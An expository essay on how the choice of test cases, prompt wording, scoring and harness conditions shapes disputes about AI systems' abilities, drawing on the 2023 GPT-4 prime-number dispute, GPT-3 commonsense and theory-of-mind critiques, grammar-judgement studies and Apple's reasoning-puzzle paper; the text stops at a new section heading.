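# Test selection, bias and adversarial collaboration in disputes about AI systems

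## How the choice of test cases can decide a dispute about an AI system

People who disagree about what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, usually base their arguments on tests. One side gives the system some problems, counts the failures and concludes that it cannot reason, or that it has become worse. The other side tries different problems and concludes the opposite. Both may report their results honestly and still be misled, because the choice of problems can determine the conclusion before anyone runs the test. One proposed remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on a test, and on what its results would mean, before they run it.

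Here, a disputed claim is a statement about an AI system that informed people contest. A test case, or item, is a problem or situation put to a system, together with a rule for judging the answer. The prompt is the text the system receives, and one test case can be turned into many prompts. Test selection is the choice of which test cases and prompts to try and which to report. Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases shown differ systematically from the cases the claim is about. A researcher who borrows a convenient set of problems in good faith can introduce it as easily as a partisan who looks for embarrassing ones.

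### The prime-number dispute of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply to a prompt). By early summer many users were convinced that it had got worse. Some suspected OpenAI of degrading it to save computing costs, which OpenAI denied. The suspected decline was unusually easy to test, because OpenAI offered developers two frozen copies of the model, or snapshots, one from March and one from June, and anyone could put the same question to both.

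Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared March and June snapshots of ChatGPT on several tasks. In the task that became famous, they asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves). According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March snapshot answered correctly 97.6% of the time and the June snapshot 2.4%. In *Fortune*, Confino (2023) rounded this to a fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem" and put the figures in the headline.

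All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored 0%. Such a test cannot distinguish the ability to recognise primes from a tendency to give one of the two answers.

The numbers came from an earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which examined what a model produces after committing to a wrong yes-or-no answer. The study deliberately used only primes. This made the correct answer always "yes", so that each mistake would come with a false factorisation that could be checked. GPT-4, for example, justified one error by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. Using only primes is sensible for collecting false justifications. It became a problem only when the same numbers were used to support a claim about how well a model can tell primes from other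 numbers.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are whole numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves. Each was the product of two primes, lay in the same range as the numbers in the original test (1,000 to 20,000) and had no factor below 30, so that shortcuts such as looking at the last digit would not work. The March snapshot of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June snapshot called nearly all of them composite. The pattern was reversed for GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that "all four models are equally awful", because each gave its usual answer more or less regardless of the number.

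Chen and colleagues then revised their paper. They kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites of their own, drawn uniformly from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, including easy ones. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A large drop for GPT-4 had reappeared, though it was about a third of the size of the original one, and the snapshots were not equally awful on this set.

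### What the arithmetic shows

A program that answers "composite" to every question scores 0% on a test of only primes and 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites. The June snapshot behaved almost like this program. In the breakdown that Chen and colleagues published, it was right on 499 of the 500 composites and 12 of the 500 primes, or 511 out of 1,000. It answered "composite" to 98.7% of the questions (the paper's text gives 99.7% because of an addition error).

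The March snapshot scored 84.0% on the balanced set and 97.6% on the primes in it. Since the other half of the set was composites, it must have scored 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4% on those, which matches the published breakdown of 352 out of 500. Yet the same snapshot had called almost all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime.

The choice of composites explains the result. There are 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and 11,401 of them (about 67%) end in an even digit or a 5. Only 906, roughly one in nineteen, have no prime factor below 30, and the critics took all of theirs from those. A program that looked only at the last digit, answering "composite" if it was even or 5 and "prime" otherwise, would score 83.7% on average on the revised test, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored in March, but zero on the critics' composites.

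The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, and the model's few errors on primes suggest a less consistent method. But the sample answers in the revised paper fit this explanation fairly well. In March GPT-4 correctly classified 16450 and 9175 as not prime, which the last digit is enough to show, but it misclassified 4323 as prime after generating the false statement that 3 does not divide it.

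The even split between primes and composites is also a choice. Of the 19,001 whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, only 2,094 (11%) are prime. If each snapshot's accuracy on primes and on composites stayed the same, the March snapshot would get about 73% right on numbers drawn at random from that range, and the June snapshot about 89%. The June snapshot would score higher on any mixture with fewer than about 24% primes.

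| Source of the answers | Primes only | Half primes, half composites with no factor below 30 | Half primes, half composites drawn uniformly | All whole numbers in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% | 11% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Last digit only | 100% | 50% | 83.7% | 71% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | about 50% | 84.0% | about 73% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | about 50% | 51.1% | about 89% |

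The "about" figures for GPT-4 are calculated from the published results, and nobody seems to have run the test in the last column. That test would be a bad argument for the June snapshot, since a program that always gives the same answer does just as well. Comparing the same two snapshots can show a collapse, a tie, a marked decline or an improvement, depending on which numbers are in the test.

### Capability and behaviour

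The finding that GPT-4's behaviour had changed survived the criticism. A system's behaviour is what it does under a given prompt, while its capability is what it can do under some prompt, perhaps one that nobody has tried yet. Narayanan and Kapoor tied this distinction to the way companies build chatbots. A model gets its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is very expensive. Companies then fine-tune it, a cheaper step that they repeat regularly and that brings out some capabilities and suppresses others. One would therefore expect behaviour to change a good deal between March and June while capability stayed about the same. Narayanan summarised this as "behavior change, not capability decrease" in a remark quoted by VentureBeat.

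Nobody disputed the change in behaviour, which was large. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. In March GPT-4 complied, with replies averaging 638 characters; in June the average was 3.9 characters, about enough for a bare "No". The critics reproduced this result. They also granted that such a shift can ruin an application built around the old replies, and that it is "little comfort" to a frustrated user to hear that the capability still exists. By then the authors and their critics were closer to each other than to the headlines, and Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

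The capability question is less settled than the critics' wording suggests. Showing that the June snapshot had kept an ability would require a prompt that brings it out. The revised paper tried two prompts, and June scored 51.1% with the request for step-by-step reasoning and 51.0% without it. With only two prompts tried, these results are weak evidence that the capability was lost, and they are no evidence that it was kept. In slides for a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability, although they held that for prime numbers there had been little capability to lose.

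When asked in March whether 19997 is prime, GPT-4 listed every prime up to the number's square root, stated that none of them divides it, and concluded that it is prime, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor cited this reply as an imitation of reasoning. Chen and colleagues printed the same reply in their revised paper as an example of correct reasoning steps, and added that a second run on the same number did check each divisor explicitly. More test cases would not resolve this disagreement, because it concerns what should count as carrying out the check. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that there is a grey area. They would have accepted a reply that printed the remainder for each divisor, but might not accept one that merely asserted that none of them divides the number.

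### Four kinds of claim

Part of the confusion in 2023 arose because readers interpreted the sentence "GPT-4 has got worse at primes" in different ways. Claims about AI systems come in at least four logical forms, and evidence that settles a claim of one form can be useless for settling a claim of another.

The most modest claim about an AI system is that something can happen, for example that GPT-4 can call a prime number composite or justify an error with a false factorisation. One genuine case proves such a claim, however the investigator found it and however many attempts failed first, provided that the investigator recorded the prompt and settings and interpreted the answer correctly. Claims that a system has a capability are usually of this kind, since they require only that some prompt brings it out. The main worry is then that the system succeeded by luck, since a correct "yes" to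 a single yes-or-no question shows very little.

A single counterexample refutes a claim that something always or never happens, but no number of agreeing cases proves it. "It cannot test whether a number is prime" is a strong claim because it covers all prompts. A score of 2.4% under one prompt is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. One transcript with every remainder correctly worked out would refute "it never actually carries out the check". If no one finds a counterexample, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked and whether they wanted to find one.

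A claim about how often something happens needs much more evidence, because the test cases have to represent the whole population of cases the claim covers, for instance by being drawn from it at random. GPT-4's accuracy was 97.6% on primes and 84.0% on an even mixture of primes and composites. Nobody has shown that the questions people really ask resemble either set, so neither figure can be taken as its accuracy on prime-number questions in general. A list of striking failures, however long, doesn't show how often a system fails.

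Claiming that one system beats another, or its own earlier version, means comparing two rates, so both systems need the same cases, conditions and scoring. Even then, the result may depend on the mix of cases. The March and June snapshots were given identical questions, but which one did better depends on the share of primes. When one system does better on some kinds of case and worse on others, there is no overall winner until somebody decides how much each kind should count, based on what they want the system for.

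### Where choice enters

Comparing the scores of two tests with the same name can mislead people if the tests use different cases. In April 2026, developers were complaining that Anthropic's AI model Claude had deteriorated, and benchmark scores seemed to confirm it. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reported the researcher Paul Calcraft's objection that the scores came from different sets of test cases. He saw only limited differences on the cases that the sets had in common.

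The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of test cases. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same 500 primes that later caused the trouble, and found that it made 374 mistakes when they asked directly and 37 when they added "Let's think step by step". An investigator could have published a true figure to show either that GPT-4 was hopeless at this task or that it was good.

The conditions of a test include everything around the prompt, such as the tools the model has, how much computation it may use, and what it retains from earlier in the session. Many of these depend on the harness, the software that surrounds the model. By Anthropic's account, the complaints of 2026 were largely about such conditions. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three changes affecting Claude Code, its programming tool, and related products. According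 to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March. Later that month, a faulty update began deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning at every turn. In April, a new standing instruction capped the length of replies, which lowered results by about 3% in a later quality test. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes a company statement that "the models themselves didn't regress". The users were right that the product got worse. But anyone testing the bare model through the developer interface, which Anthropic says was unaffected, could just as reasonably have concluded that the users were imagining the decline.

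The scoring method can also decide a dispute. Chen and colleagues also gave both snapshots 50 programming problems, with an instruction to return only code, and sent the replies unedited to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June replies had extra characters around the code, which format it neatly on a web page but stop it from running. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported early objections to this way of scoring from Narayanan and from the software engineer Simon Willison. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the judge again, the June snapshot passed 70% of the problems and the March snapshot still passed 52%, so the decline became an improvement. Both scores are legitimate. The 70% is relevant to the claim that GPT-4 writes correct programs, and the 10% to the claim that it follows instructions, since the June snapshot was explicitly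 told to return only code and did not.

Scoring can hide a difference between models as well as create one. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) tested language models on mathematics and scored separately whether they reached the right final answer and whether they identified the mathematical structure behind the solution. Models with similar final-answer scores could differ sharply in how well they identified the structure. People could therefore argue for a long time about which of two such models is better at mathematics, with both sides citing accurate scores.

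At the last stage, reporting, people other than the investigators begin to choose which results get attention. GPT-4's result on prime numbers was reported around the world, while the opposite change in GPT-3.5, found in the same experiment, got little attention. Corrections are also reported selectively. The newsletter item *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* said that Narayanan and Kapoor had tested the models on non-primes and found far better performance. This was true of the June snapshot of GPT-4, which called nearly every number composite, but the March snapshot did far worse on non-primes.

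### Choosing after the result and agreeing before it

Narayanan and Kapoor chose their composite numbers well. They gave a reason for each restriction, described how they generated the numbers, and exposed a real flaw. But they chose them after seeing the result they doubted, and they chose the kind of number most likely to reveal a fixed answer. Chen and colleagues then made their own defensible choice of numbers, and a large decline reappeared. Neither side had agreed in advance to accept the other's numbers, and neither was obliged to. A third party could then have proposed testing the whole range of numbers and found an improvement.

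If the two teams had talked before either of them queried the snapshots, they would have had to agree on whether the claim was about GPT-4's capability or its behaviour, which numbers it covered and in what proportions, how many prompts to try on a snapshot before counting a failure against it, and whether a list of divisors with no divisions shown counted as reasoning. They would also have had to write down which results would change each team's mind. Some of these questions have no single right answer, and the teams might have failed to agree on one or two of them. Knowing where they disagreed would have been useful in July 2023, when most of the public argument was about whether a score had fallen from 98 to 2.

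## The view that a well-chosen counterexample is enough

Many critics of AI systems would see no need for such an agreement. They argue that if a developer claims a model has a general skill, one clear failure on an easy problem refutes the claim, no matter who chose the problem or how long they searched for it.

The psychologist Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, uses an example from arithmetic to argue that an informative failure should outweigh a high average score. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but a machine that had only memorised a table of small products would do just as well on the easy questions. Only the failure helps to show whether the machine can multiply or has memorised the table.

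The argument depends on the word "completely". People who know long multiplication also sometimes get 213 × 261 wrong, and one mistake wouldn't show that they had only memorised their times tables.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. A good result therefore supports a claim strongly only if P(a result at least this good | the claim is false) is low. The 100 easy multiplications fail this standard for the claim that the machine has learned a method. A machine that had memorised the answers would also get them all right, so the probability is about 1, and another thousand easy questions would not lower it. A good critic tests a claim severely by choosing cases where it is most likely to fail.

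Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, discusses how this idea applies to neural networks that recognise objects in images. These networks seem to match or beat people at the task, and many researchers infer that they do it in a similar way. Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, consider this remarkably weak evidence. Any network that does the task well would be highly accurate, whether or not it works like human vision. Bowers and colleagues give several examples of researchers who claimed strong similarities without severely testing them, and they partly blame peer review.

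Love and Mok (2023), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win redux*, objected to a related article by the same group. They thought its approach would replace networks that have some ability to recognise objects with toy models judged against a checklist of laboratory findings. They argued that this neglects the most basic test, whether the model can do its job. Critics of language models run the same risk, because a list of odd failures may reveal a lot about how a system works but very little about how much of its task it can do.

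### GPT-3 and the grape juice

By August 2020, hundreds of media outlets had written about OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published a hostile assessment, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), in MIT Technology Review. It included six short texts that they had begun and GPT-3 had continued. In one, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another, someone giving a dinner party has to get a table through a narrow doorway, and GPT-3 had the person cut the door in half with a table saw. According to the article's subtitle, GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

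Marcus and Davis also published everything they had run, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). The list has 157 tests, made from about 80 distinct prompts. They ran most prompts twice, once at a setting where GPT-3 always returns its most probable output and once with some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered reasonably (a manual form of adversarial filtering). They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so nobody can now work out GPT-3's failure rate on everything they wrote. If they dropped as many prompts as they kept, and GPT-3 would have handled all the dropped ones, that rate would be about 22% instead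 of 45%.

The full list also gives some idea of how they chose the six. In the article, a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette shifts to the founding of a cremation association. At the other setting, the same prompt produced a sensible ending in which the cigarette butt is stuck in the glass, and Marcus and Davis marked it as a success. The dinner-table prompt also had a successful version, in which the host has to take the table apart. The article linked to the list, but readers who didn't follow the link saw only the failures.

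Yet the list contains better evidence for the critics than the article did. It includes versions of the juice story with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant in place of grape juice. At the non-random setting, GPT-3 had the drinker end up in hospital in all three, and Marcus and Davis marked all three as successes. With grape juice, GPT-3 had the drinker die. A program that ended every such story with a poisoning would get three out of four right, much as a program that always answered "yes" would have got full marks on the all-prime test of 2023. The grape juice failure therefore makes the three successes weaker evidence that GPT-3 understood the stories, which a count of successes and failures would not show.

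Marcus and Davis expected defenders of GPT-3 to reply that a different wording would produce the right answer, and they had found one that did. Given a long introduction and a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". Marcus and Davis argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a good objection to relying on the model. It is weaker against the narrower claim that suitable elicitation can bring out the ability, though GPT-3 could also have chosen correctly between the two options by luck.

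The defenders then chose the cases. An anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning*, took questions that the previous model, GPT-2, had failed, found that GPT-3 handled them well, and concluded that Marcus was wrong. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander retested six of GPT-3's failures on a newer version of the model, which got four right and one wrong, with one answer in doubt. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They reran 80 prompts from the original set and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. One of the new failures was a sum about frogs on a log that the 2020 version had got right.

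They agreed that bizarre answers had become much rarer, but the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, a difference well within chance for samples of this size. They also graded the answers themselves, and strictly. They described one of the 32 failures as "fine except for the suggestion that you ask for a fork" to eat soup.

### How many failures a search will find

Suppose a model answers 95% of some kind of question correctly, and a critic tries 100 of them, each independent of the others. On average the critic will find five failures. The probability of finding at least three is one minus the probability of finding none, one or two:

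1 − (0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸) ≈ 1 − (0.006 + 0.031 + 0.081) ≈ 0.88

A critic who tries enough prompts will usually find enough failures for an article, even if the model is rather good. To collect six failures, the number that Marcus and Davis printed, a critic would need an average of 12 attempts with a model that fails half the time, 120 with one that fails 5% of the time, and 600 with one that fails 1% of the time. A reader who sees only the six failures can't tell which of these models produced them.

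Mayo's standard also counts against the critic. Finding three failures is not a severe test of the claim that a model is usually wrong, because the critic would probably find them even if the claim were false.

Real searches don't follow this formula exactly. Critics look where they expect trouble, which makes failures easier to find. After one failure they tend to write similar prompts, so a list of ten failures may reflect two or three separate weaknesses. Even a rough report of the number of attempts helps. Davis, in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), described his results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one story. Still, a complete count gives the failure rate only on problems the critic thought of.

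One counterexample is enough to refute a company's claim that its model never does something. When the dispute is about how often a model fails, critics who pick their examples can reply that the other side does too. Developers decide which demonstrations to show, and Bowers and colleagues suspect that a bias towards positive results also affects research on neural networks. Marcus and Davis also complained that OpenAI put off their requests for access while giving it widely to the media, so a colleague had to run their tests for them. In that situation a list of failures is a fair correction to the impression that demonstrations leave, and it would be odd to hold it to a higher standard than the demonstrations. But a hundred picked successes and a hundred picked failures show only that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which few people doubted, and can't be used to estimate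 how often it succeeds.

### False beliefs and altered stories

Theory of mind is the ability to track what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories in which a character has a false belief. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 such tasks to several models. GPT-3.5 solved 90% of them, about as many as seven-year-olds, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

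In one task, a bag full of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. Asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, Mark moves it to a box and goes out too, and John comes back. GPT-3.5 put the probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket at 98%.

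Ullman altered these two stories in eight ways and put them to GPT-3.5 using the same method.

| Change to the story | Expected answer | GPT-3.5's answer and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | not chocolate | chocolate, 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
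| The cat's containers are transparent | box | chest (in place of the basket), 94% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around | box | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | box | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% |

GPT-3.5 gave the answer to the original story every time. The last case is perhaps the most damaging, because the change makes the story hardly any harder and the question is about the character who moved the cat.

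The results for a second sentence, about what Sam loves eating, were less uniform. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" here as well, and Ullman traced the mistake to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had apparently reversed the answer. This supports his view that the model's success was fragile, but it also shows that a trivial change to a prompt can produce a counterexample. He said he had not listed every case he tried, so his eight stories can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

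Kosinski then rebuilt the test, crediting reviewers and critics. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) describes the new version. Each of the 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three controls in which the character should have a true belief, and a reversed copy of all four, with the label and the contents swapped, for example. Each story has two prompts, and a model must get all 16 right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 now solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

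Part of this fall may come from the scoring, because each task has 16 prompts and one wrong answer fails the whole task. A model that solves 20% of the tasks could have answered anywhere from 20% to 95% of the individual prompts correctly. For a model that solves 75%, the range is 75% to 98%.

Two of the controls resemble Ullman's alterations. In one, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label, and in the other, a cousin tells her what is in it. GPT-4 passed both on the popcorn story, answering "popcorn" 88.5% and 99.6% of the time. The criticism had led to a better test, and GPT-4 mostly passed it, while GPT-3.5 mostly failed.

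### When an altered problem is a fair control

An alteration is a fair control if it changes something the claimed skill should respond to and leaves the rest of the problem unchanged. For example, Kosinski's simplest control makes the label match the contents, so a model that answers as if every character in such stories is mistaken will get it wrong.

Ullman's transparent bag also requires the model to connect transparent plastic with being able to see the popcorn, and then connect that with what Sam believes. Ullman, who wrote the altered stories, concedes this with his coauthors in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). A model might fail because it lacks theory of mind, because it doesn't apply what it has learned about transparency, or because the story has become more complicated. They recommend stating such extra demands and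 adding controls for them. One control could be to ask what Sam sees before asking what she believes.

Some of the altered stories may not have a single right answer. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to believe that the bag is full of anything in particular, yet the model has to complete the sentence. In another story, Mark phones John about the cat, but the story still ends with the original line that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether the call is supposed to have informed him.

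Wording can also suggest the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues discuss an item from another test in which a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as video, and the engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The expected answer is that she believes her boss. But the word "confusingly" prepares readers for somebody to be confused, and people generally assume that a storyteller mentions a label for a reason.

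Giving an altered item to people is the obvious way to check whether it is as trivial as it looks. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tried alterations like Ullman's on 757 people as well as on GPT models. The models did poorly, as before, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. If failing such an item showed that someone lacks theory of mind, people would lack it too. As Hu and colleagues point out, the models still did significantly worse than the people, so there is a difference to explain, but it is smaller than it seemed to critics who assumed that people would get everything right.

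Strachan and colleagues also ran a control that worked well. In one of their tests, a character makes a tactless remark, such as calling a friend's new curtains horrible, and the key question is whether the speaker knew that the curtains were new. The right answer is always no. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did better than people on this test. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, the model's advantage proved illusory, possibly because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

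Changing a story's content and changing its structure test for different kinds of memorisation. Strachan and colleagues wrote new false-belief stories with the same logic but different content, and the models' answers were still nearly perfect, so the models can't simply have been repeating published stories. Ullman changed the structure, which tested whether a model had learned a standard plot, in which the character who was away always looks in the wrong place.

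### What a later success would show

There seem to be no published scores for models from 2025 or 2026 on either Marcus and Davis's prompts or Ullman's eight stories. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on results for GPT-4, which passed a classic false-belief test but sometimes failed reworded versions. Current models would probably pass most of the old items, but this would be weak evidence of a general skill because the items have been public for years.

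Hu and colleagues describe one version of this problem, "training away", in which the developer updates the model on a failure that critics have published, and the model then gets that case right without solving such problems any differently. They compare this to a multiplication program that adds every question it misses to a lookup table. Ullman foresaw this and gave it as his reason for not publishing a systematic way to generate more altered stories. But this means other people can't use his method to produce new items, and the critic still chooses the cases. Critics can also keep inventing new tests. Davis's online index, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, runs to April 2025 and includes a piece on AI-generated pictures of bicycles. Hu and colleagues call the resulting cycle of new models and new tests "Whac-a-Model".

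Ullman also argues that one could reasonably deny theory of mind to a model that passed every variation. People judge minds partly by what they know about what produces the behaviour. For example, nobody feels obliged to reply to a recorded message that says "have a nice day". A test can therefore be valid for children but not for a machine. Kosinski thinks that machines that behave as if they had theory of mind would matter even to people who deny that they have it. Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to this difference. Most of the positive evidence is about whether models give the same answers as people, and most of the negative evidence is about whether models reach those answers by the same kind of computation.

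Ullman's position is coherent, but if no set of right answers could show that a model has theory of mind, then no set of answers can severely test the claim that it doesn't. Someone who holds this view therefore needs evidence about what happens inside the model and, as Hu and colleagues note, would first have to decide which internal computations count as theory of mind.

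## The view that a failed test may be the test's fault

Defenders of an AI system often respond to a published failure by blaming the test. There is a good argument for this response, although it can be a lazy excuse. A system that writes a correct proof must have been able to write it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have misread an ambiguous question, run out of room for its answer, or needed a tool that the testers withheld. It may even have given a correct answer that the answer key counts as wrong.

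Critics who conclude that a system can't do something therefore have to rule out other explanations for its failure. That takes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts to try to bring out what the system can do. Failure after one hurried prompt is weak evidence of inability, much weaker than failure after weeks of work by people who want the system to succeed.

A small calculation shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Imagine a test with enough defects that a system with the ability would still fail it one time in three, while a system without the ability would pass one time in a hundred by luck. For someone who starts out undecided, the probability that the system has the ability becomes:

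- after a pass, 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.01) ≈ 98.5%
- after a failure, 0.333 / (0.333 + 0.99) ≈ 25%

The pass is nearly conclusive, unlike the failure, but only if systems rarely pass by luck. If the test is a single yes-or-no question, a system without the ability passes half the time. The probability that the system has the ability is then 57% after a pass and 40% after a failure, so neither result is strong evidence. Memorised answers also weaken the evidence from a pass, because they let a system succeed without the ability.

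### Competence and performance

Following Noam Chomsky, linguists distinguish competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence because they are tired still knows English.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, he was concerned that testers often give people and machines the same task in different ways, so a difference in scores may not reflect a difference in competence. The article also cites work by Hu and Frank showing that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

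A tester can demonstrate a system's capability but can only infer its competence, the knowledge that is supposed to explain what the system does. People who agree on every test result can therefore still disagree about competence.

### Asking a model about grammar

An exchange in the journal PNAS in 2023 and 2024 depended on this distinction. The argument is still relevant, although the models it concerned are long out of date.

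Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested three OpenAI models on 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical. They asked each model ten times about each sentence, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were right in 57% of the 2,400 answers, where guessing would have given 50%, and they often changed their answer to the same sentence. About three quarters of all answers were "yes", as were 89% of those from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Together with that model's accuracy of 55.6%, this implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about 84% of the ungrammatical ones.

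Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that this test required more than a knowledge of grammar. To answer the question, a model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means, and many people speak a language well without being able to discuss its rules. Instead of asking, they directly measured the probability a model assigns to a string of words. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue (linguists call this a minimal pair) and checked whether the model assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one. For example, "I ate an apple" should get a higher probability than "I eated an apple". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, had already compared asking models with measuring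 their probabilities.

The models scored at or near 100% on minimal pairs for every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another ("the trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won"). People also did badly on those sentences, getting 47% right.

Hu and colleagues found two other faults, one in the answer key and one in the instructions. Dentella and colleagues had classed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, yet 43% of their own human participants accepted sentences of this kind. The instructions required people to press one of two keys but let the models reply in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, even when scored with the disputed answer key.

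The two versions of GPT-3 that both teams tested, however, still scored near chance with the improved instructions. The better wording stopped one of them from saying "yes" but did not make its judgements accurate.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that their critics had replaced judgements of single sentences with comparisons between two, although people had judged sentences one at a time. The objection is serious, because a model can rank every pair correctly even when no cut-off in probability would separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found this pattern in 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. A sentence's probability depends on its meaning as well as its grammar, so comparing probabilities isolates grammar only when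 the meanings are nearly the same, as in a minimal pair.

The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concluded that the original negative results need strong qualification. That seems right if the claim is about what the models had learned. But the original test was better for checking whether someone could ask one of these models if a sentence was correct and trust the reply. The two older models failed that test under both sets of instructions.

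### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 a much more public dispute began over reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, tested several of them on puzzles whose size could be increased one step at a time:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
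- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding or jumping into a single gap. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

The models had to list every move, and a program marked the whole answer as a failure if any move was wrong. The researchers took 25 samples at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per reply (tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write).

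Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost nothing, at around seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote out more working as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had most of their token allowance left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

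### The output limit

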